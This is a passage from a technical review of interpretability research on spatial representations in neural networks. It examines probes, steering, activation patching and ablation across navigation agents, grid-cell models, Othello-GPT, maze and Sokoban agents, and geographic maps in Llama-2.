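Researchers could also make memory necessary for a sighted agent, for example by training it to reach a goal and then return to its starting point with the camera off. If a map appeared in this agent but not in one that could see all the way back, the cause would be the need to remember rather than poor eyesight. If neither experiment produced maps, the blind agent's map would look more like a quirk of its particular training. The section on vision models and robot policies describes a study of a sighted agent on a real robot that also bears on the conjecture.

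### What sighted agents represent about their surroundings

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, examined sighted agents in simulated rooms. Some agents had to find a named object, and others had to reach given coordinates. All had recurrent memories, and the researchers also tested untrained copies.

Every network was moved along the same paths, which a person had chosen to include collisions and repeat visits. A nonlinear probe was then trained to predict which points around the agent were reachable. The points lay on three circles centred on the agent, in 12 directions.

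The better of the two object-finding agents succeeded in 46% of its episodes. Using the agent's memory, the probe predicted whether a nearby point straight ahead was reachable with a correlation of 0.45, much better than it did with untrained networks. Its predictions were best in front of the agent and worst behind it, so the agent had learned something about obstacles, but mostly about those in view. The probe predicted the agent's distance and direction from its starting point no better than it did with an untrained network.

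For the agents that had to reach coordinates, the probe could predict reachable points in every direction, including behind the agent. These first results looked more like a map, but the probe could do the same with untrained networks.

Dwivedi and colleagues found out why by removing one input at a time. These agents receive the distance and direction of the target at every step. When the researchers replaced these readings with noise, the probe did best on points within the camera's view. When they blanked out the camera instead, it did best on points behind the agent. They suggest that a change in the distance to the target shows that the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be reachable. The agent's apparent knowledge of its surroundings in all directions therefore came largely from the current camera image and its last step.

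The agents also depended little on this information. Dwivedi and colleagues fixed selected units at their average activity so that those units no longer carried information. Fixing the 50 units most useful for predicting reachable points hardly changed the performance of an agent that had to reach coordinates. In the object-finding agent, doing the same made paths less efficient but slightly raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more. Fixing just ten units that tracked whether the target was visible reduced efficiency more.

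These experiments tested only points a few steps away, so they can't rule out a larger map in the same agents. The results fit the conjecture, because the agents mostly represented information about obstacles that they could get from their current inputs. Without the untrained baseline, the agents that had to reach coordinates would have seemed to have better maps than the ones that had to find objects.

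### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists have often looked for maps in single cells instead of decoding them from whole populations. A place cell in the hippocampus is active when the animal is in a particular location. A grid cell, in a neighbouring region, is active at many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have the same pattern, each shifted relative to the others.

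Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review theories of why the brain has grid cells. They argue that these cells exist for path integration, and a simplified example shows how that could work.

Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. Representing them with place cells would take 12 cells, one for each position. Two grid modules can represent them with seven. The first module has three cells, each active at every third position, and the second has four cells, each active at every fourth. At position 7, the active cells are number 1 in the first module and number 3 in the second, because those are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. After one step forward, the active cells are 2 and 0, a combination that occurs only at position 8.

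Each module can make this update using only its own active cell and the animal's movement, and the same rule works everywhere in the corridor.

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, networks trained on it might develop them too. Dorrell and Whittington describe three influential attempts to test this. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to track their position from their movements and found units with grid-like and striped patterns, but the grids were often square instead of hexagonal. Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a large network trained by reinforcement learning. Sorscher and colleagues later questioned whether those units were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

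Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer hexagonal patterns in networks trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. The simulated cells had an unusual activity pattern, with a peak surrounded by a ring where activity fell below its normal level.

### The dispute over grid units

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that the grid units came from design choices such as this one. Dorrell and Whittington explain that the peak and ring together favour patterns with one particular spacing. If the network's activity also can't go below zero, the best pattern with that spacing is hexagonal. The researchers who trained the network had not built grid cells into it, but they had chosen targets that would produce them. The method often produces no grid cells when the targets are more realistic place cells.

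Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded with two more papers. One disagreement was over how precisely researchers had to tune the settings to get grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for precise tuning is a fatal flaw, since the brain could have the right settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because real place cells don't fit the peak-and-ring shape well.

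They still conclude that path integration helps explain grid cells. Networks that only have to encode position can produce hexagonal patterns, but the lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves later used a different set of constraints to train a path-integrating network that developed several aligned modules.

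Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral, since one of the theories they favour is their own. The editors at *eLife*, which published their review, also thought the evidence for the path-integration account was less definitive than the review sometimes implied. Even according to the review, the network needs the right constraints as well as the right task.

Dorrell and Whittington describe standard recurrent networks in which units with striped patterns, rather than the grid units, seem to carry out path integration. The networks can still path-integrate without the grid units.

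In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict its next sensory observation from its movements and incomplete earlier observations, without using simulated place cells as targets. Of the network's 2,048 units, 58 met their criterion for grid cells and 307 met their criterion for place cells.

The number of grid units depended on the network's design here too. Each unit either always excited other units or always inhibited them, a rule taken from biology. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, the number of grid units fell from 58 to 3. Across ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights, the average was 30, with a standard deviation of 19. The count also depends on how a grid cell is defined, and it rose to 542 when they lowered the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1.

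Place units appeared under nearly all the settings the researchers tried. This is less surprising given that they generated similar observations for nearby locations. A unit that responds to one kind of observation will then tend to be active in one area.

Grid units are a poor marker of whether a large trained system has a map. Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from their blind agent without establishing whether it had any grid units. A language model could have a map without grid units, or have a few grid units because of some detail of its training.

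### Place units in networks that never navigate

Place units also appear in networks with no connection to navigation, which is an even more basic problem. Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for them in networks that classify objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures in 24 directions from each of 289 positions on a square area of floor. They passed the pictures through several networks, including a vision transformer, and trained linear probes to predict the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall.

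At positions left out of the training, the probes did much better than random guesses or always choosing the centre of the floor. They also did so on networks with random weights.

Many units in these networks met criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, border cells (active near walls) or head-direction cells (active when the animal faces a certain way). Most responded to a mixture of location, walls and direction. The researchers then removed the units that best fitted each type and retrained the probes. The errors barely changed, much as they did when the same number of units was removed at random. Removing the units with the largest probe weights increased the errors more, but the probes could still recover some spatial information, which means that this information was spread widely across the network.

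A probe trained in the same room can learn to decode position from the untrained networks because pictures from neighbouring positions look alike. Even after an untrained network scrambles a picture, the result carries some information about where the camera was.

Three reviewers for *eLife* raised objections. One suspected that the room was unusually easy because its walls have distinctive features that could identify each view. The same reviewer noted that place cells and head-direction cells in rodents persist in the dark, which a network that receives only images can't explain. Another asked why the paper left out grid cells, and argued that training the probes on position had in effect turned an image classifier into a navigation system. Luo and colleagues replied that linear probes are standard in neuroscience and that the same information could be decoded from untrained networks.

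The third reviewer, who was the most critical, thought many of the supposed cells looked like units responding to a particular view. For example, a "border cell" might respond to a wall only from a certain angle, whereas border cells in the brain often don't depend on direction. The reviewer also argued that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't test spatial cognition. To show that place units are unimportant, Luo and colleagues would need to remove them from a network while it navigates.

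Luo and colleagues answered that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis that researchers should rule out before claiming a special role for a type of cell, not as a model of the brain. They also planned to test other environments and blurred images.

The objections to the paper's claims about animals are strong. Place cells in the brain may well be more selective than these units, and much of the evidence about what they do comes from experiments that disturb them. But the warning about artificial networks is sound. Finding place-like units in a large vision model, or decoding the model's position in a familiar room, is very weak evidence that training gave it a map. The third reviewer's point about removing units applies to both sides, because removing units from a probe's input can't show what a navigating agent would do without them.

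### What survives

This warning applies less to the floor plans decoded from the blind agent than to most of the other evidence. Luo and colleagues trained and tested their probes in a single room, so the probes could learn what each part of it looked like. The blind agent's decoder was tested in houses new to both it and the agent, using a memory formed without any pictures. It also did much better with the trained network than with an untrained one. The transplanted memory passed a similar test, and it improved navigation as well as decoding.

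This supports the fairly narrow claim that a blind recurrent network trained only on rewards can store some of the layout near its path in a form that another network can use. Wijmans and colleagues note that they tested agents only on the floors of houses, with perfectly reliable movement, and that each memory lasted for a single short episode. They also note that they did not work out how the network builds or stores its map.

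The small-agent results give little reason to expect a stored map in a robot with a wide camera view or a language model with a whole grid in its prompt, because both have more in common with the sighted agent than with the blind one. The results give more reason to expect a stored map in a large model that has to find its way through places it can no longer observe.

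## Interventions on spatial representations in small networks

Decoding an accurate floor plan from an agent's memory doesn't show that the agent uses it, because a probe can find information that no later layer uses. Researchers have mostly tested for use by altering spatial representations in small networks trained on board games, mazes and street grids, where it is easy to work out what the network should do after the change.

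### Three interventions on one robot

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to reach a charger it can't see. Its network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which both hold the distance to the charger in metres, positive if the charger is to the east and negative if it is to the west. The robot goes east if $a_1$ is positive, west if negative, and stops if zero. No other part of the network uses $a_2$. A single distance is much simpler than a map, but it is enough to show how the tests work.

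A linear probe on either activation would score an $R^2$ of 1, so probing can't distinguish the activation that controls the robot from the one that does nothing.

**Steering** pushes the activations along a probe's direction until the probe's output changes. Suppose the charger is two metres to the east and the activations are (2, 2). A probe trained on both activations would weight them equally, so researchers subtract 4 from each to make the probe read −2, or two metres west. If the network uses the map, it should then act correctly for the altered layout, and in this example the robot turns west.

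**Activation patching** takes the new values from another run, the donor, in which the charger is two metres to the west. The robot should then act according to the donor's layout, while everything else, such as its goal, stays the same. The memory transplant between blind agents was similar to this method, except that the second agent had learned to use the memories it received.

**Ablation** sets activations to zero. If those activations hold a map the network uses, the robot should lose the ability to find the charger but keep any skills that don't depend on the layout.

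| Intervention | Activations | Robot's move |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | East |
| Steer along a probe on both activations | (−2, −2) | West |
| Steer along a probe on $a_2$ only | (2, −2) | East |
| Patch $a_1$ from the donor | (−2, 2) | West |
| Patch $a_2$ from the donor | (2, −2) | East |
| Ablate $a_1$ | (0, 2) | Stops |
| Ablate $a_2$ | (2, 0) | East |

Ablation is the least informative of the three interventions, because many more changes will break a robot's behavior than will send it to a chosen place. Zero can also be a meaningful value. The robot stops when $a_1$ is zero because zero represents a charger right beside it, so the robot still has a location for the charger, but the wrong one.

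### A board inside a move predictor

The best-known interventions of this kind come from work on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

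A probe with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong on the trained network, only slightly better than on the untrained one.

Li and colleagues then used the nonlinear probe to edit the model's representation of the board, adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The model made 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones, against 2.68 without the edit. It made 0.06 errors per position on boards that no legal game could produce, so it was not just reproducing moves from similar games.

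The edit had to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, but the next layer flipped it back because attention brought in unedited information from earlier tokens. Editing five consecutive layers worked best. A similar reversal could be one reason single-layer patching later failed in GPT-OSS-20B.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model does represent the board linearly. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations record whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Earlier probes had classified discs as black or white. Relabelling them "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%. Steering the activations along the new probe's directions at every layer left 0.10 errors per position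 after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one.

The difference between "black" and "mine" resembles that between allocentric and egocentric coordinates. Researchers who probe only for compass positions could miss a linear map encoded relative to the agent, or wrongly conclude that the map is nonlinear. The wide gap between linear and nonlinear probes on GPT-OSS-20B's grid might have a similar cause.

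### Does Othello-GPT hold one coherent board?

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses information about individual squares, but not that it works out the complete board before choosing its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the correct full board. Editing the board representation still changed its moves late in the game, so they suggest that the model has several mechanisms, some of which don't need the whole board.

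*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from summer 2024, describes a model that works out the state of the board from many local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. The report also identifies neurons that respond to specific disc patterns that make a move legal. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average, while the probability of moves to other squares changed by 0.03%.

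Commenters on the report questioned whether local rules are an alternative to an algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many small checks if it ran on parallel hardware. A transformer also can't use its finished board from the previous move to compute the next one, because no layers are left by the time the board is finished. These are good objections. A messy computation can still produce a coherent board, so coherence has to be tested separately.

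In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test that uses only a model's predictions. If two different openings lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, while a second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, scored 0.00.

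Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes also recovered a board from the championship model, though their lowest error rate was 9.4%. The two models have the same architecture, but the championship model was trained on only about 140,000 games, so the amount of data may matter as much as the style of play. A probe can recover most of a board from a model even when the model's predictions are inconsistent with that board.

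*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the research to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and presents the similarity of their internal representations as more direct evidence that they represent the board. These findings are useful evidence that a board representation exists and of its format, but more decoding won't show whether the models use it.

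### Opening a wall in a maze

Mazes are closer to navigation, since solving them depends on which places connect. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the connected pairs of cells in random order, then gives the start and the target, and the model writes out the route cell by cell.

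Linear probes could reconstruct the whole maze from the activations at a single token, the one just before the route begins. The task doesn't require this, because a transformer could look up each connection in the prompt as needed. The maze also became easier to decode at about the same point in training that the model improved on new mazes.

Yet the same 9.6-million-parameter model sometimes produced routes that went through walls. On one set of new mazes, its routes reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of them were valid. When a route was invalid, either the model's internal representation of the maze was wrong or the model didn't use it, and the probes can't distinguish between these explanations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left causal tests for later work.

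Early attempts to steer such models along a linear probe's direction failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) suggest why in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the features should represent, although Spies and colleagues used labelled mazes to find the features that matched connections.

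Two transformers of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, parts of the first layer copied the two cells of each connection into the semicolon that follows it in the prompt. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan had a feature for each connection plus a general one that it used at every semicolon. In Stan, a probe's direction would mix the two, so changing the activations along that direction would also disturb the general feature.

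Spies and colleagues then switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't contain. In successful cases the model took a route through the new opening, as expected if it uses these features as a map. Switching features on worked better than switching them off, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The prompt may also contribute, because it lists only the connections that exist. Adding a connection contradicts nothing in the prompt, but a deleted connection is still in the original tokens, where later layers can read it.

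Stan's results show how an intervention can fail for a reason unrelated to the edit itself. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, but removing one never did. The mazes used for removal had one more connection than the mazes Stan was trained on, and Stan couldn't solve them even before the edit. It could sometimes handle that many connections when the researchers added the extra one directly to its activations.

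### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets around a walled grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves do. The agent's hidden state is a grid with a set of activations for each square of the board.

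For each square, linear probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's hidden state than on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares made little difference, so the agent stores this information square by square.

Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The agent extends these routes from both ends and replaces ones that turn out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different plan, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out that plan.

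*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels of the network's hidden state represent future moves. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes position, and they extend a route step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route, erasing its last few steps and letting another route emerge. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that a chess network also represents future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its choice of move in some positions.

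The Sokoban studies give strong evidence that the agent uses an internal spatial representation, but it is a plan rather than a remembered layout. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it does not need to remember the walls. Its knowledge of what moves do is at least partly in the weights, which the theorems about world models allow. The plan's format also depends heavily on the architecture, because the network's grid lined up with the board before training began. Language models have no such grid, so there is little reason to expect them to represent plans in the same format.

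### The same network with and without a map

The blind agent and a language model differ in size, training and much else, so a comparison between models of the same size is useful. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained three copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on 4-by-4 grids. Each location has a random two-letter name that changes from grid to grid, so a model can't memorise a layout and has to work it out from a walk such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

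- The **foraging model** learned to predict the next direction and location in random walks of 120 steps.
- The **shortest-path model** received a walk that visited all 16 locations exactly once, then had to write the shortest path between two of them.
- The **hybrid model** began as the shortest-path model and had further training on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, again with a shortest path to find.

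The foraging model handled new situations best. On 5-by-5 grids, which were new to it, 98.3% of its next steps were correct. On ordinary walks, its accuracy was perfect after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11 and rose above 96% beyond 30. Early in a walk, the model strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is always possible. Baumgartner and colleagues think it starts with this simple rule and switches to a map once it has covered enough ground.

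The shortest-path model scored 100% on its own task and 0% when the walk had any other length. The hybrid model stayed above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps but averaged 42.2% on 5-by-5 grids.

Linear probes found coordinates in the foraging model. Their $R^2$ rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8, and the directions for the two axes were nearly perpendicular. In the last two layers, the activations were instead grouped by which moves a location allows, with groups such as corners and edges. The shortest-path model showed no such map. Its activations for the top and bottom halves of the grid were nearly mirror images, so it barely distinguished a location from its reflection.

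The main causal test used walks that loop back to their start, such as north, west, south and then east, after which the model has to name the starting location. Baumgartner and colleagues set the hidden states of every direction word except the last to zero at the input to one layer, and left the location names intact. If the model still needed the earlier directions at that layer, it should fail.

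For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging model's accuracy was near zero when Baumgartner and colleagues intervened on the direction words at early layers, and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had transferred whatever it needed from the directions into other tokens. Going out and back needed much less processing, and accuracy recovered fully by layer 2. The shortest-path and hybrid models recovered only gradually and depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these two models keep recomputing position from the moves, a form of path integration, rather than building a stable map.

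Baumgartner and colleagues used activation patching to study how the foraging model takes a single step. They copied the first layer's output at a direction word from a donor walk into a second walk that had a different direction at that point. In 97.4% of trials, the model then moved in the donor's direction from its current location in the second walk. In 2.2%, it named the donor walk's next location. The copied activations therefore mostly encoded a direction, such as east, rather than a specific next location.

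The match between the probe scores and the loop test is good but indirect evidence for a map, because the intervention removed the directions rather than the coordinates that the probe had found. A more direct test would shift a location's decoded coordinates and check whether the model then names a different neighbour. The comparison between models is also imperfect. The loop test applied only to the foraging model, while the others had to find shortest paths. The models also differed in the length of their walks, and the shortest-path models learned only from the answer, not from the walk before it.

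Even so, the three networks have the same architecture and the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. A network's training task can determine whether it develops a detectable map, and a larger model could easily lack a map that a smaller one has. The hybrid model's results also suggest that a network can keep using its old method after further training on more varied data.

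Goal-directed training doesn't always prevent maps, since the blind agent also learned by trying to reach goals. More likely, the shortest-path model didn't need a map because it could exploit regularities in its walks, which always had the same length and visited each location once. The blind agent had no such regularities to exploit. Both results fit Wijmans and colleagues' conjecture that a network develops a map only when nothing simpler works.

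### A street map that doesn't fit together

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger test on Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes as lists of compass directions. One set used shortest paths, another used shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction in a route.

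By the usual measures, the models had learned the city's layout. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 96% to 99% of the routes they generated for new trips were valid. A linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer.

Vafa and colleagues then applied the test they had used on Othello. Here it checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. They also sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one to force it off course.

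| Training routes | Parameters | Probe accuracy | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The continuation test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one sampled continuation is acceptable after one route but not the other. The detour test is a fairer practical test, and a driver with a good map would pass it easily. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters performed very differently on both tests. This again suggests that the difference comes from training rather than size, although the random-walk model also learned from nearly three times as many tokens.

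To draw the map implied by a model's directions, Vafa and colleagues started with the true intersections and no streets. They generated routes for 6,400 random trips and followed each one turn by turn:

1. If the drawn map already had a street from the current intersection in the stated direction, they followed it.
2. If it didn't, but the real city had such a street, they added the real one.
3. If neither had one, they invented a street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for longest.
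4. If the intersection already had the maximum number of streets, they gave up on the route.

This procedure favours the model, since it draws a false street only when no real one fits. Even so, the map drawn from the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets between their ends. Isolated errors could not explain this result, because when Vafa and colleagues put random errors into true routes at the same rate, the procedure produced a map much closer to the real one.

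The probe and the drawing conflict less than they seem to, because the probe tested for the model's current intersection, whereas the drawing showed which intersections connect. A network can track its location while representing the connections poorly. The drawing is also based only on the model's outputs, so it could miss a better map in the activations that the model doesn't use. It does show that these models don't choose turns using a consistent street map.

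### How patching misleads

A patch can succeed even when the network doesn't use what the researchers patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when researchers replace only part of an activation vector, such as its component along one direction. That direction can combine a part that carries the information but has no effect on the output with a part that can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies in normal use.

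The corridor robot can show this if it gets a third activation, $a_3$, that is always zero in normal use. The robot's direction now depends on $a_1 + 2a_3$, and $a_2$ still does nothing. With the charger to the east, the activations are (2, 2, 0). In the donor run they are (−2, −2, 0). Suppose researchers patch only the component along the direction $(0, 1, 1)$, in which $a_2$ and $a_3$ rise and fall together:

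$$(2, 2, 0) - \frac{(4, 4, 0)\cdot(0, 1, 1)}{2}\,(0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, -2)$$

The first vector in the fraction is the difference between the two runs. After the patch, $a_1 + 2a_3$ is −2, its value in the donor run, and the robot turns west. The difference between the runs came from $a_2$, which the robot never uses, and the effect came from pushing $a_3$ to a value it never normally takes. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the researchers have found where the network stores the charger's location. Patching $a_2$ or $a_3$ separately would have changed nothing, so testing the parts of a direction one at a time can reveal the mistake.

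A patch can also copy a decision instead of a map. If activations from a late layer make the robot turn west, they may encode the charger's location or only the decision to go west. Researchers can test which by choosing a donor whose layout calls for one move from the donor's position and a different move from the receiving agent's position. The receiving agent should make the right move for its own position if the patch copied a map, and repeat the donor's move if it copied only the decision.

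Failed patches can also mislead. Later layers may restore the original information, as they did in Othello-GPT, or the edit may disturb something else, as editing along a linear probe's direction probably did in Stan. A failure counts as evidence against a map mainly when the same method has already worked in the same network on information the network is known to use.

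## Spatial information in large language models

The networks in the last section each learned one small world, such as a board, a maze or a city. A large language model learns facts about the whole planet from its training text. It can also answer questions about a room described only in the prompt.

A large language model stores the location of Lisbon in its weights and can retrieve it from the name alone. The layout of a newly described room exists only in the model's activations, and the model has to assemble it while reading. The blind agent also had to assemble the layout of each new house, so described scenes are a closer comparison with small agents than geography is. However, most research on spatial information in language models is about geography.

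### A world map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from a database built on Wikipedia. They ran each name through three sizes of Llama-2 and kept the hidden state at the name's last token. They then trained a ridge probe at every layer to predict latitude and longitude, and repeated this for places in the United States and in New York City. These are the $R^2$ scores on held-out places, 60% of the way through each network:

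| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Increasing model size tenfold raised scores little for the world but much more for New York, where most of the places are obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that a large enough model could eventually learn the layout of individual cities.

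Part of this trend may come from the probe, because probe scores tend to rise with the number of activations and the largest model has twice as many per token as the smallest. This effect is probably small, because $R^2$ fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 when Barenholtz compressed the 7-billion-parameter model's activations to 300 numbers.

Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the model represents a place's location when it processes the name. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. About a quarter of the world place names also indicated the location by including a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and attention can carry "Iowa" to the last token.

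### Holding out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time to test whether their probe's map came from country labels alone. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong position. When the unseen area was a New York borough, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing.

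Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe supplies the conversion to latitude and longitude. They concede that the model could instead have a hierarchy of labels. For example, Portugal might share labels such as "Iberian" and "southern European" with Spain, and a probe trained without any Portuguese towns could use those labels to place one roughly.

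Barenholtz ran a harder version of the test, leaving out one continent at a time. Predictions from every representation he tried, including Llama-2's, were then less accurate than guessing the average position of the missing places. This is compatible with the result for countries, because a missing continent leaves the probe with no nearby places to learn from, and $R^2$ heavily penalises placing a region in the right direction but thousands of kilometres off.

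If Llama-2 had a single coordinate system that a linear probe could read, a probe trained on the rest of the world should have been able to locate places in Africa. The results are good evidence that large models contain geographical information, but much weaker evidence that they store it as a map.

### Editing the geography

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that Llama-2 uses this information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They set one of these "space neurons" to zero while the model read Wikipedia, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most.

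For one neuron, nearly all of the ten examples came from descriptions of climate, often the letters of a standard classification that separates tropical from temperate places. For another, the missing word was usually "Europe", as in a sentence about the continent's oldest cities. Both lists make sense for neurons that carry a rough location, but the paper reports no comparison with other neurons. It also reports an experiment that steered one neuron, but that neuron was for time. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

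In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to alter how two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), represent location. They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates, then changed the models' hidden states in small steps until a probe's prediction moved towards or away from a city's true location.

In their first test, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved the cities' decoded locations towards their true locations, fell when they moved them away, and stayed the same when they added random noise. The classifier isn't part of the language model, so the test can't show what the language model does with the information. Moving a city towards its true location also gives the classifier information about its country.

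A more revealing edit moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. This is the pattern expected from a map, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and ended "is located in the country of", and Chen and colleagues edited the twelfth-layer hidden state at the end of the city's name. Moving the decoded location towards the city's true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy to nearly zero.

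Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-Neo uses its spatial representations, and suggest that it had little room for improvement because it was already close to its best. That could be right, but a push towards the correct location stops there, while a push away can move the hidden state far outside its normal range, where almost any prediction would fail. A random push of equal size would have tested this, but they report none for this experiment. They also don't report whether moving Tokyo's represented location to Buenos Aires made the model write "Argentina".

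This is some evidence of use, but it falls well short of the Othello edits, after which the network's moves fitted the altered board.

### Can word associations produce a map?

A simpler explanation of Llama-2's map is that nearby places appear together in text. In 2009, long before large language models, Louwerse and Zwaan showed that word statistics could recover the relative positions of cities. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three small language models were no better than static word vectors at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark object that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters.

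An invented example shows how word counts can produce a map. Four towns are evenly spaced along a road. The table gives a score for how much more often than chance each pair of names occurs close together, where 0 means no more often than chance. Each town's score with itself is an arbitrary high value.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Birch** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
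| **Cedar** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Dale** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Methods that learn word vectors in effect compress a table like this, giving each word a list of numbers that can be used to approximately rebuild the scores. In this example, the direction in which the four vectors differ most puts the towns at −1, −0.41, 0.41 and 1. They are in the right order and roughly evenly spaced, although the table contains no positions. A linear probe only has to stretch this line to fit the real road.

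Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the general case. Their score for two words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

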